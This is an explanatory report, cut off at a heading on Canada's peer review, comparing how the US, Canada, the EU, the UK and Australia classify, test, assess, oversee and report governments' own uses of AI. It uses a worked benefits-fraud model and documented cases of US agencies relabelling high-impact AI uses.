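# How governments control their own use of AI: risk documents, human oversight and enforcement

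## What governments' rules for their own use of AI consist of

Governments use artificial intelligence to screen benefit claims, sort visa applications, shortlist candidates for public jobs and identify criminal suspects. Binding directives and official guidance set out how public servants may buy, build and run AI systems. Together, these make up a government's governance doctrine for AI. They are separate from the rules for companies, which account for much of the law on AI.

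Most of these rules regulate use cases rather than technologies. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025), which Australian agencies follow, defines a use case as a specific application of an AI system to an objective or a task. If one office uses a language model to draft press releases and another uses the same model to summarise asylum files, those are two use cases, and the second is subject to much stricter requirements.

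### Why the state has rules of its own

*Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) notes that governments shape daily life as few other organisations do, because they provide access to benefits, licences, emergency services and justice. A person who needs disability support usually has only one agency to apply to, whereas a borrower who distrusts one bank's scoring model can apply to another bank. An agency therefore doesn't lose customers over a bad model as a company does, so the pressure to fix the model has to come from somewhere else.

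Public decisions also carry legal force. When an agency refuses a licence or orders a repayment, it changes what a person may do or must pay, and the state can enforce the result. This legal effect helps define which decisions Canada's rules cover. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to administrative decisions, meaning those that an authorised official makes under powers from an Act of Parliament or the Crown's prerogative and that affect legal rights, privileges or interests.

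Officials must also use their power fairly. Under the Canadian directive, as in administrative law more widely, the more a decision matters to a person, the more procedural protection officials owe that person. This can include notice, a chance to respond, reasons and a way to challenge the outcome. AI makes the duty to give reasons especially hard to meet, because an official who does not know why a model gave a claimant a high risk score cannot give the claimant any reasons to dispute. Canadian departments must therefore explain to people how and why an automated system produced its decision. For all but the lowest-impact systems, they must also announce beforehand that an automated system will be used.

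The same documents also encourage agencies to use more AI. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* (2025), the Australian government accepts an "elevated responsibility" to adopt AI safely and also aims to adopt it faster. American policy emphasizes adoption more strongly. The main federal instrument is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which the White House Office of Management and Budget addressed to the heads of all executive agencies. Agencies must remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements", and each must have a Chief AI Officer, who both promotes AI and oversees compliance with the safeguards. One argument for combining these duties is that an official who has to deliver the technology has reason to design safeguards that staff can follow, but the duties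 conflict whenever a safeguard would delay a launch.

### Advising and deciding

A system decides when its output takes effect without any act by an official, as when software refuses a permit and the letter goes out. It advises when an official receives the output and then makes the decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* uses the corresponding terms "full automation" and "partial automation", and the directive covers both. Partial automation includes systems that make the final decision subject to an officer's review, systems that settle an intermediate point on the way to an officer's decision, and systems that only give the officer a score, a recommendation or a summary.

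The Canadian directive covers systems that replace or assist human judgment. This includes software that summarizes files, because an officer who reads a summary instead of the file bases the decision only on what the software included. The directive does not cover software that applies a legal minimum age of 18 or checks that an applicant has filled in every field, because these tasks neither replace nor assist judgment.

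Other governments use different tests for when their rules apply. The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people special protection against automated decision-making, which Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025) describes as deciding by automated means without human involvement. American agencies' strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. AI can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. The UK Government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* applies to tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact directly with the public.

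Each way of deciding which systems the rules cover has a weakness. A test of human involvement gives an agency a reason to add a person who approves everything. The American test removes that incentive, but the agency's own officials judge whether a system's output is a principal basis for a decision, and a model can play a central part in a sensitive process without meeting the definition. Canada's test is the hardest to avoid, but it takes the most work to apply because it covers many modest tools.

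A hypothetical benefits agency screens 100,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 are overpaid. Its model flags 80% of the overpaid claims and 5% of the correct ones, and each flag can lead to a repayment letter. The system decides if the flag alone triggers the letter, and it advises if a caseworker opens the claim and chooses whether to send the letter. A claimant who receives the letter may see no difference.

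Agentic systems blur the distinction further. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government describes a shift to these systems from tools that answer questions and support decisions. A person sets an agentic system's goal and boundaries, but the system plans its own steps and uses other software to reach the goal. It may settle dozens of small points before an official sees anything, so a rule that requires only that a person make the final decision could miss most of what happened. The Canadian wording already covers agentic systems of this kind because it includes systems that make one or more decisions in a series leading to the final one.

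### The chain of controls

The documents use different terms, but agencies that follow them go through much the same sequence of steps. They classify the use, test and assess it, accept the risk that remains, supervise the system while it is in use, report on it, and correct what goes wrong.

Classification comes first because the later duties depend on it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requires Australian agencies to check every new use case against a set of criteria during the design phase and record the result. American agencies decide whether the use is high-impact. Canadian departments fill in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire whose score puts the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. Unlike later errors, a mistake in classification can exempt a system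 from the strict rules altogether. If the benefits agency wrongly records its model as a minor clerical aid, nobody has to test it, sign for it or supervise it under those rules.

American agencies must apply seven minimum risk management practices to high-impact use cases: testing before deployment, an AI impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, remedies or appeals for the people affected, and feedback from users and the public. Agencies must test for expected real-world results even when the vendor does not share its code and data, for instance by querying the service and checking the outputs. The AI impact assessment, also part of the testing stage, is a written analysis of the system's purpose, data, likely effects and safeguards, and someone in the agency who was not involved in development must review it. Canadian departments complete their assessment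 at the start of design and again before launch, to check that the answers describe the system the developers built.

Testing cannot remove every risk, so a named person has to decide whether to go ahead. In the United States, that person signs the impact assessment. Agencies must place the power to accept risk at the "lowest appropriate level", preferably with an official who is accountable for the programme's results. Canada has required more senior approval for riskier systems. Under the 2023 text of its directive, the deputy head of a department approves a system at the third impact level, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, approves one at the fourth. Australian agencies must put each high-risk use case under a designated board or a senior executive. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) covers an earlier step, in which the departmental board should ideally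 sign off the department's risk appetite (how much risk of each kind its leaders will accept). A junior official probably knows the system better than a minister does, but also has more to gain from its launch.

Human supervision begins when the system goes into use. A person may be "in the loop", approving each case before it takes effect, or "on the loop", watching a system that acts by itself. Canada's 2023 text allows systems at the two lower impact levels to decide without direct human involvement, but requires a human to make the final decision at the two higher levels. American agencies have more discretion. They must provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits the harm from a malfunction.

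Reporting lets people outside a project know that it exists. Most American agencies must publish an inventory of their AI use cases every year. Canadian departments publish the final results of each impact assessment on a government website. British departments publish records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a common template for describing public bodies' algorithms. Australian agencies keep an internal register and report their high-risk use cases to a central office, the Digital Transformation Agency, but they need not publish the register.

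Agencies need to correct both wrong decisions and the AI systems that produce them. A person who receives a wrongful repayment letter needs a human to review the case and reverse the decision if necessary, and the agency also has to repair or stop the model that produced the letter. American agencies must offer a timely review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. They must also safely discontinue any high-impact use case that does not comply with the minimum practices, unless the Chief AI Officer has granted a waiver, a written exemption from a specific requirement. Australian agencies must review each high-risk use case at least every twelve months.

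Agencies return to an earlier stage when a system changes significantly. Canadian departments must update the assessment when a system's functions or scope change. Under Australian guidance, officials should also watch for changes that a vendor makes to a product without any decision by the agency.

### The instruments and their legal force

The consequences for an agency that ignores these instruments differ considerably. M-25-21 is an order from the centre of the executive to the rest of the executive branch. By its own terms it "does not create rights or obligations for the public", so a claimant cannot rest a case on the memorandum alone. Canada's directive similarly binds departments as government policy, and the Treasury Board can respond to a breach with any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows.

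The EU's AI Act, legally the strongest of the five instruments, is legislation that applies to public authorities as well as companies. It assigns separate duties to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A benefits agency that buys a model is a deployer. ByrneWallace Shields' *AI Act Amendments Approved* advises organisations to work out early which role they occupy. The Act's main provisions for high-risk uses do not yet apply. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that the European Parliament gave final approval to a delay on 16 June 2026, after industry pressure and doubts that the EU would publish its supporting guidance in time. The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

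Britain relies on several documents, some more binding than others. The AI Playbook of February 2025 is guidance, with ten principles that the UK Government says civil servants "should uphold". The UK Government's *How-tos and resources* now complement and update it. The transparency standard is mandatory for departments and for arm's-length bodies that serve the public, according to the UK Government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*. Departments must also comply with it to satisfy the government's controls on digital spending, as PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reported. Data protection law also sets statutory rules for automated decisions. Hogan Lovells notes that new rules came into force on 5 February 2026, replacing the provision Britain had inherited from the GDPR.

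| Instrument | Version | Whom it binds | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: memorandum M-25-21 | 3 April 2025, replacing M-24-10 | Executive agencies, including independent regulators | Binding inside the executive; no rights for the public |
| EU: AI Act | As amended in 2026 | Providers and deployers, including public bodies | Legislation that applies directly in member states |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | As amended on 24 June 2025 | About 97 federal institutions; not the tax agency or the armed forces | Mandatory government policy |
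| UK: AI Playbook and related guidance | Playbook of February 2025, with later resources; risk toolkit of 8 September 2026 | Civil servants; the ATRS covers departments and public-facing arm's-length bodies | Playbook and toolkit advisory; ATRS mandatory policy |
| Australia: Policy for the responsible use of AI in government | Version 2.0, effective 15 December 2025 | Non-corporate Commonwealth entities (bodies legally part of the government itself) | Mandatory government policy |

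These rules largely exclude national security. The American, Canadian and Australian rules exempt national security systems or the bodies that run them, and British departments can claim a national security exemption from the transparency standard. Some of the state's most coercive uses of AI therefore fall under other policies, or under rules that the public cannot read.

Several of the rules are new. American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices. Australian agencies have until 15 December 2026 to implement the impact assessment requirement, as the Digital Transformation Agency explains, and until 30 April 2027 to deal with use cases already running. Canada has the longest record. Its directive has applied to new systems since April 2020, and the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists amendments in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2025 amendment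 was intended to strengthen the accountability of senior officials and the testing and monitoring of systems.

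## How a use of AI comes under the strict rules

A US agency first has to establish whether a piece of software counts as AI. Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) excludes systems that run only on rules written by people. It therefore doesn't cover a program that stops a benefit whenever the claimant's recorded income passes a fixed limit, even if the program stops the wrong people's benefits. Even a simple model is covered if it learned from old cases which claims look suspicious.

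### The American test

The agency then applies the definition of high-impact AI. The decision or action for which the output is a "principal basis" must affect at least one of six interests:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
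- strategic assets, such as high-value property or classified information

M-25-21 contains no definition of a principal basis, and agencies that take a use out of the category usually rely on those words.

OMB also lists fifteen categories of use it presumes to be high-impact. Five involve physical danger: critical infrastructure and emergency services, the movement of robots and vehicles, attack and active defence, hazardous chemicals and biological agents, and the engineering of equipment or public works that could injure people if they failed. The other ten are healthcare, access to government buildings, sanctions and trade controls, limits on protected speech, policing, risk assessments of foreign nationals, biometric identification in public places, benefits and services, federal employment, and translation that is legally binding or directly informs a decision. The benefits category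 covers applications, checks on continued eligibility, fraud detection, penalties and biometric login to a benefits system.

The memorandum describes this presumption in two ways. In one passage, uses in the fifteen categories are "automatically presumed" to be high-impact. The introduction to the list, however, limits the presumption to AI that already serves as a principal basis for a decision. Under the second wording, an agency would have to determine whether the AI meets that condition before the presumption applied. That is the hardest question, so the presumption would add little once it was settled. The federal inventory fits the first wording better because it has a separate label for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but determined were not.

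To rebut the presumption, an "appropriate agency official" documents why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the Chief AI Officer. The Chief AI Officer does not have to approve the determination but can overturn it at any time. OMB receives the document only if it asks for it. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and its justification, as far as the law and government policy allow.

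A pilot can be exempt from the minimum practices even when the use is high-impact. It must be limited in scale and duration, and the Chief AI Officer must certify it and track it centrally. People must be able to opt in or out where possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. An agency has to try a tool on some real claims to learn how it performs on them, but the people who made those claims may be affected before the impact assessment is finished. Canada's exemption is narrower as written, because the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's directive excludes systems in test environments but applies to systems in production.

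### Why human review does not settle the question

A use of AI can be high-impact even when a human oversees it. According to OMB, harm can still arise when the AI "merely informs" a decision, when the software silently takes no action and nobody notices that a decision was made, and when the officials involved do not know how far the AI influenced them. In the benefits example, the model flags 5,750 claims a month, of which 800 are overpaid and 4,950 are false alarms. A caseworker can reject a bad flag, but the model's output has already determined which claims get a second look.

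Under a footnote in the same memorandum, AI can form part of a process in a high-impact category without meeting the definition, because its output may not be a principal basis for the decision. An agency with an advisory tool can therefore argue that the decision rests on the file, because its official reads the file and would have reached the same decision without the output. This will often be true, as with a search tool that finds a visa applicant's old records. But the definition refers to "a" principal basis, not "the" principal basis, so an output can qualify even when other evidence matters just as much.

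The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used this argument for ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts information for immigration officers from records such as warrants. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, DHS determined that ELITE was not high-impact because it outputs only standardised addresses. Standardising an address is clerical work, and an officer still decides what to do with it. But the tool's full name is Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement, and an address can determine where officers go.

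Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, would ask instead whether the output is part of the decision-making process. She told FedScoop, in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that this line is much easier to determine. Her test would also bring in many modest tools, as Canada's does. The dispute predates the current memorandum. The online forum Just Security criticised DHS for its narrow reading of similar wording in the Biden-era rules.

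### How agencies have used the labels

An agency that labels a use of AI high-impact commits itself to all seven minimum practices, but it can record a decision that the use is not high-impact in a few sentences. The agency that wants the tool makes this decision, and the people whom a wrong label would harm have no part in it. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid the high-impact label, though removing it can also be correct.

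Agencies reported 3,611 AI use cases for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop reports that 12% of them, about 430, were high-impact, and that agencies presumed another 110 to be high-impact but determined that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, who analysed the inventory, said many agencies justified these determinations on "principal basis" grounds.

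The share of AI uses classed as high-impact ranges from 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs to under 1% at the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed two among nearly 450. A low share proves little by itself, because it can reflect the stage an agency's AI has reached. NASA had one high-impact use among 425 and explained that most of its AI is still in research.

The health department's case is harder to judge. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* traces a tool for handling reports about the safety of children released from the department's care. In 2024 the department labelled the tool safety-impacting, a forerunner of the high-impact label, and according to its entry, the tool would recommend which reports to prioritise. A very similar entry for 2025 mentions only extracting data and checking that forms are complete, and the department determined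 that this use is not high-impact. The lower label is reasonable if officials removed the ranking function, but if they only removed the sentence describing it, the children lost a safeguard. The department did not answer FedScoop's questions.

The label had more immediate consequences in April 2026, when documentation of the minimum practices was due. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports three sets of changes that month.

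The Environmental Protection Agency relabelled an AI-powered records management system as not high-impact. A system that files documents may well not affect anyone's rights, and the agency described its review of existing uses as routine. But it posted the change after the deadline, while its one deployed high-impact use still did not meet all the requirements, which could suggest that it relabelled the system to avoid the stricter rules.

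The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365. These are general office products, and the laboratory may have been too cautious when it first applied the label. But the rules regulate the use rather than the product, and an employee can use an office assistant to tidy an email or to summarise a colleague's disciplinary file. The department did not respond to a request for comment, so outsiders cannot tell which uses it considered.

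Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them from deployed back to pre-deployment, which exempted them from the requirements. This is the easiest of the April changes to defend, because OMB tells agencies to discontinue high-impact uses that do not comply, and the department filled in the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. It would not be defensible if staff kept using the four tools after their status changed, and the inventory entries alone are not enough to rule that out.

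DHS made similar changes when it updated its inventory in July. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason, and erased the risk management information it had published. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy group, objected that the agency had done the work and then deleted the evidence. The agency may have removed the information simply because it was no longer required after the downgrade.

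Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to pilot status, although DHS had reported that it became operational in September 2025. The agency may have scaled the tool back, but it gave no justification, and ten months is long for a limited-duration pilot. By contrast, the Transportation Security Administration reclassified a screening tool as high-impact and published information on its safeguards.

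### The hiring memo

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM)'s *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), issued on 27 August, lists four kinds of hiring AI that are generally not high-impact: drafting job announcements and interview questions, supporting the evaluation of applicants, checking files before a final offer, and analysing completed hiring in aggregate. OPM consulted OMB, but its views are not official OMB determinations, and each agency must still make and document its own determinations.

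Aggregate analysis is the easiest to accept, because no decision about an individual applicant depends on it. Evaluating applicants is much more contentious, since OMB's fifteen categories include pre-employment screening. OPM's test is what actually justifies the decision. For example, an AI system might summarise an application against the job requirements. If an official reviews the whole application, judges it against those requirements and justifies the result from the original documents, OPM would typically not consider the summary a principal basis. If officials in practice approve the AI's output without reviewing the record, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

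OPM applies the same reasoning to AI that scores and ranks candidates. Such a use can stay outside the high-impact category if each score traces back to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's own answers, and an official can check how the system produced it. If nobody can check the score, the use is probably high-impact, even if an official certifies the score.

In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, argued that agencies had been overly cautious. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80. Starr also described the incentives as the opposite of what critics claim. In his account, an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misuse, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring, so many staff do nothing. This is a fair point about individual employees, and it would explain some of the labels that agencies later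 lowered.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the guidance generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), he objected that a summary or recommendation can strongly influence who gets a job without being subject to the minimum practices.

The disagreement is about whether busy reviewers will read applications in full or rely on the summary. Reading every application in full reduces the time saved, and an 80-day target gives officials a reason to trust the summary. To guard against this, OPM says agencies should sample outputs for accuracy, especially where a determination would remove an applicant. Its model form also commits agencies to reconsider the label if audits show that the review is not working. But once an agency decides that the use is not high-impact,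 M-25-21 no longer requires the ongoing monitoring that could reveal the problem.

### Canada's score

Canadian departments answer a questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat rather than deciding whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. Questions about data and the system's impact on people account for 107 of the 169 risk points.

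Call the risk points R and the mitigation points M. The current score S is then:

- S = R, if M is below 80% of its maximum (61.6 points)
- S = 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of its maximum or more

The department turns S into a percentage, presumably of the 169 available risk points. Up to 25% is level I, 26% to 50% is level II, 51% to 75% is level III and anything higher is level IV.

Suppose the benefits agency's answers give its model 90 risk points and 61 mitigation points, one short of the threshold. S is then 90, or 53% of 169, which puts the model at level III. With one more mitigation point, S drops to 76.5, or 45%, and the model is at level II. The 2023 directive requires a human to make the final decision from level III up, so that one point could determine whether the model may send repayment letters by itself. The same deduction would move any model with a raw score from about 86 to 99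 from level III to level II.

Another weakness of the questionnaire is that departments that do not know an answer must select the lowest-scoring option, which makes the system look safer on a risk question. The second assessment before launch should correct some of these answers, and departments must be ready to provide documentary evidence. The final results are public, so an outsider can challenge a particular answer, which is much easier than challenging a general statement that an output is not a principal basis.

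### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) sets out two routes into the high-risk class. One covers certain regulated products and their safety components. The other, which matters more for public agencies, covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including policing, migration and employment. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the annex also covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

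Article 6(3) exempts some of these systems if they pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence a decision. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares material for a person's assessment, improves work a human has already finished, or detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment.

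This resembles the American argument about advisory tools, but according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the exemption is not available for profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate, for example, someone's behaviour, reliability or finances. A risk score for a claimant is a clear example.

Under the draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads them, human involvement does not affect how a system is classified. According to Gowling WLG, another law firm, splitting a system into modules does not affect it either. The developer of an agentic system therefore could not avoid the strict rules by presenting each component as a minor preparatory step.

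The provider decides whether the exemption applies. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in a public database, as the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) points out. However, providers have their own reasons to prefer the lower risk class. The high-risk duties do not yet apply, so there is no European record to compare with the American relabelling.

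### The benefits model under each scheme

| Scheme | The flag alone sends the repayment letter | A caseworker opens the claim and decides |
|---|---|---|
| United States | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, but the agency can argue that the caseworker's review is the basis of the decision |
| Canada | Covered; the score sets the level, and levels III and IV rule this design out | Covered; the score sets the level |
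| European Union | High-risk | High-risk, because the model profiles claimants |

The American agency has the most room to argue. It could argue that the model does not detect fraud, since many overpayments are honest mistakes, but the benefits category also covers decisions on continued eligibility. It would have a stronger case if it showed that caseworkers review the original records for each flagged claim and often reject the flag. It could also postpone the question by certifying a pilot in a few offices.

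A simpler tool would probably fall outside the strict rules in all three schemes. Software that only copied dates and amounts from scanned claim forms into a database would not be a principal basis for a decision in the United States, would neither replace nor assist an official's judgment in Canada, and would be a narrow procedural task in the EU. If the agency later added a function that ranked the claims by how suspicious they looked, it would have to classify the use again.

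## Testing, impact assessment and independent review before launch

When an American agency classes a use of AI as high-impact, it has to test the system and write an impact assessment before launch. The agency estimates how well the system will work and what harm it may do. OMB sets no pass mark, so an agency official decides whether the result is acceptable. A weak test won't necessarily stop a launch, but it will give that official a wrong idea of what the system does.

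### Testing a system from outside

Agencies must plan tests that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" and prepare ways to reduce the risks. A vendor's demonstration is a poor substitute for these tests because the vendor chooses the cases. The benefits agency would do better to test its model on recent claims from its own offices, including claims with missing records or irregular earnings.

When a vendor withholds its code, training data or model, the agency can still query the service. A benefits agency, for example, could submit the same claim twice, changing only the postcode, and see whether the risk score changes. It could not learn from this why the score changed or which past cases the vendor used to train the model. OMB also lets the agency give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results.

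A vendor that has seen the test cases can also tune the model to them, deliberately or not, so that it does well on the test and worse on new claims. OMB covers this problem in M-25-22, a separate memorandum on buying AI. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, says that agencies evaluating a system independently should use data that the vendor cannot access and that closely resembles the data in live use. This is hard to reconcile with sending the vendor evaluation data. An agency can reduce the conflict by keeping the correct answers to itself and using new claims for every test.

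The correct answers may be the hardest part of a test to obtain. Old case files record only the overpayments that investigators found, so a test against those files counts the model as wrong when it flags an overpayment they missed. Avoiding this would require experienced caseworkers to check a random sample of claims against the original records.

The sample also has to be large because only 1% of the agency's claims are overpaid. A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 10 overpaid ones. If the model caught 8 of those 10, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 49% and 94%. With 20,000 claims and the same 80% catch rate, the range would narrow to roughly 74% to 85%, but someone would have to check every claim in the sample.

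### Why 95% accuracy can mean mostly false alarms

The model flags 80% of the overpaid claims and 5% of the correct ones, which gives these monthly totals:

| | Overpaid claims | Correct claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,950 | 5,750 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 94,050 | 94,250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The model is right about 94,850 of the 100,000 claims, so a vendor could truthfully advertise about 95% accuracy. Software that never flagged a claim would be right about 99,000 of them and score 99%, but it would find no overpayments. Because nearly all claims are correct, the accuracy figure mostly reflects how often the model leaves correct claims alone.

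A caseworker who opens a flagged claim needs to know the precision, which is the share of flags that are right. Here it is 800 divided by 5,750, or 13.9%, so about six of every seven flagged claims were paid correctly.

Precision depends on how common overpayments are as well as on the model. Let *p* be the share of claims that are overpaid, *d* the share of overpaid claims that the model flags, and *f* the share of correct claims that it flags. Then:

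precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If the model flags 80% of overpaid claims (*d*) and 5% of correct claims (*f*), and 1% of all claims are overpaid (*p*), only 13.9% of its flags are right. If the vendor tests the same model on a set in which half the claims are overpaid, to have enough overpayments to test on, 94.1% of its flags are right. The vendor has reported its result honestly, but an agency that expects the same precision in live use will send thousands of letters to the wrong people. For at least half the flags to be right in live use, the model could flag no more than about 0.8% of correct claims.

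The model may still be worth using despite its 13.9% precision if it does better than the agency's present method. The impact assessment must set out the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", so the agency has to know how that method performs. If it opened 5,750 claims at random, it would find about 58 overpayments, far fewer than the model's 800.

Suppose instead that caseworkers already pick out 2,000 suspicious claims a month and find 500 overpayments among them, a precision of 25%. The model would find 300 more, but staff would have to open 3,750 more claims. At 20 minutes a claim, that is 1,250 hours, or just over four hours for each additional overpayment. This might still be worthwhile if the overpayments were large and caseworkers closed the false alarms before claimants heard about them. If the flag alone triggered the letter, 4,950 people a month would be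 told to repay money they did not owe.

The Department of Veterans Affairs made this kind of comparison for SoKAT, a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. GAO reports that the department retired the tool in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing solutions enough to justify the extra cost. M-25-21 came more than two years later, so it did not prompt the decision, but the case shows that comparing a system with existing methods can stop a weak one before launch.

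### What the impact assessment must contain

The assessment opens with the system's purpose and expected benefit. Agencies can support the expected benefit with specific metrics or with "qualitative analysis". Allowing qualitative analysis instead of metrics is a weakness, because an agency could write that the benefits model will help staff focus on suspicious claims without ever calculating how many of its flags will be right.

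The agency next summarises the data used to design, train, test and operate the system. It explains how the data was collected and prepared, and judges whether it suits the purpose. Where applicable, it also describes what the data contains about groups that federal discrimination law protects. For a vendor's closed model, the vendor will have to supply much of this summary.

Data can fit a task poorly in quite specific ways. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a model that estimated damage to buildings from aerial images. FEMA officials told GAO that the model struggled to distinguish between types of dwelling, and that they expected errors when it assessed regions that were not in its training images. An assessment that described the data only as "aerial imagery of disaster areas" would have missed both problems.

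The agency must also document possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and how it plans to reduce the harm. An average can hide these effects. If the benefits model wrongly flagged 9% of correct claims from one-fifth of claimants and 4% from everyone else, the overall rate would still be 5%. The agency would see the difference only if it counted false alarms separately for each group. OMB also asks about the effects of *not* using AI, which is sensible because claimants may already suffer from slow or inconsistent decisions.

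In another part, the agency sets a schedule for reassessing the system and says what it will do after a significant modification, meaning a change that makes the earlier evaluation misleading. In a further part, it summarises direct costs and any expected savings.

Agencies can easily underestimate what an AI system will cost. Officials on the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, told GAO that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the infrastructure it needs afterwards. Another Army programme rejected a proposal for targeting software whose licences alone would have cost more than $500 million a year. In the benefits example, a summary of direct costs could leave out the hours claimants spend disputing false alarms.

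### What the independent reviewer can do

An independent review is the last check before an official signs to accept the risk. M-25-21 requires only that the reviewer work within the agency and have had no part in developing the AI. An agency could therefore choose a statistician from another division, but it could also choose a colleague of the developers who reports to the same manager and has never tested a model.

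The reviewer identifies concerns and gaps in the assessment. The agency must include any comments in the file and share them with the official who accepts the risk. The memorandum gives the reviewer no veto and does not require the official to answer the comments. If the reviewer of the benefits model wrote that the 95% accuracy figure was misleading, the official would have to receive that comment but could still approve the launch the same day.

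One argument against giving reviewers a veto is that the official who runs a benefits programme has to weigh false alarms against delays and lost money, whereas a reviewer could block the model without answering for either. A reviewer's written warning also makes it harder for the official to claim ignorance later, but only if someone else eventually reads it. M-25-21 does not require agencies to publish their assessments, but OMB can ask an agency to report how it carried out the minimum practices, so someone outside the agency might read the reviewer's comments.

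The reviewer examines the impact assessment, and OMB does not require a new test of the system. If the developers tested on an unrepresentative set of claims and described that set poorly, a careful reviewer may notice that information is missing but will not necessarily have the data to supply it.

### The European assessment

Public bodies in the European Union will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains. Private organisations that provide public services have the same duty. Examples of these services in the European Commission's *Recital 96* include housing, healthcare and social services.

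The European Commission's *Article 27* page lists the contents of a fundamental rights impact assessment. The public body describes the process in which it will use the AI system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It also explains how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

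Article 27 is more specific than the American assessment about who may be harmed, but it does not ask for the expected benefit, the costs or a comparison with existing methods, and it does not require an independent reviewer. The provider has its own duties, including meeting rules on the quality of its testing data, and the public body must take the provider's information into account.

Dividing the work this way makes it harder to calculate the benefits model's precision. The provider may know how often the model flags overpaid claims and how often it flags correct ones, while the agency knows how common overpayments are. The calculation needs both sets of figures, and Article 27 doesn't expressly require the agency to do it.

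The agency must send the results of its assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 does not require the agency to wait for approval or publish the assessment. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), public bodies that enforce fundamental rights law can obtain documents from the regulator when they need them for their work, so an equality body could read the assessment even if claimants could not.

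The same amendments let an agency include or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of writing them again. However, that assessment covers how the agency handles personal data and may contain little about the consequences of a wrongful repayment letter. The amended Act also makes it easier to look for discrimination. To compare false alarms between ethnic groups, an agency needs data on ethnicity, which European law restricts. Agencies may now process such data, as an exception, to detect and correct certain biases if other data would not be enough and strict safeguards are in place, but this provision does not require them to check for bias.

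The assessment duty begins in December 2027, but for high-risk systems already in service at that point, public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the design changes significantly first. An agency that launched the benefits model next year could therefore run it for more than two years before the duty applied.

### Canada's peer review

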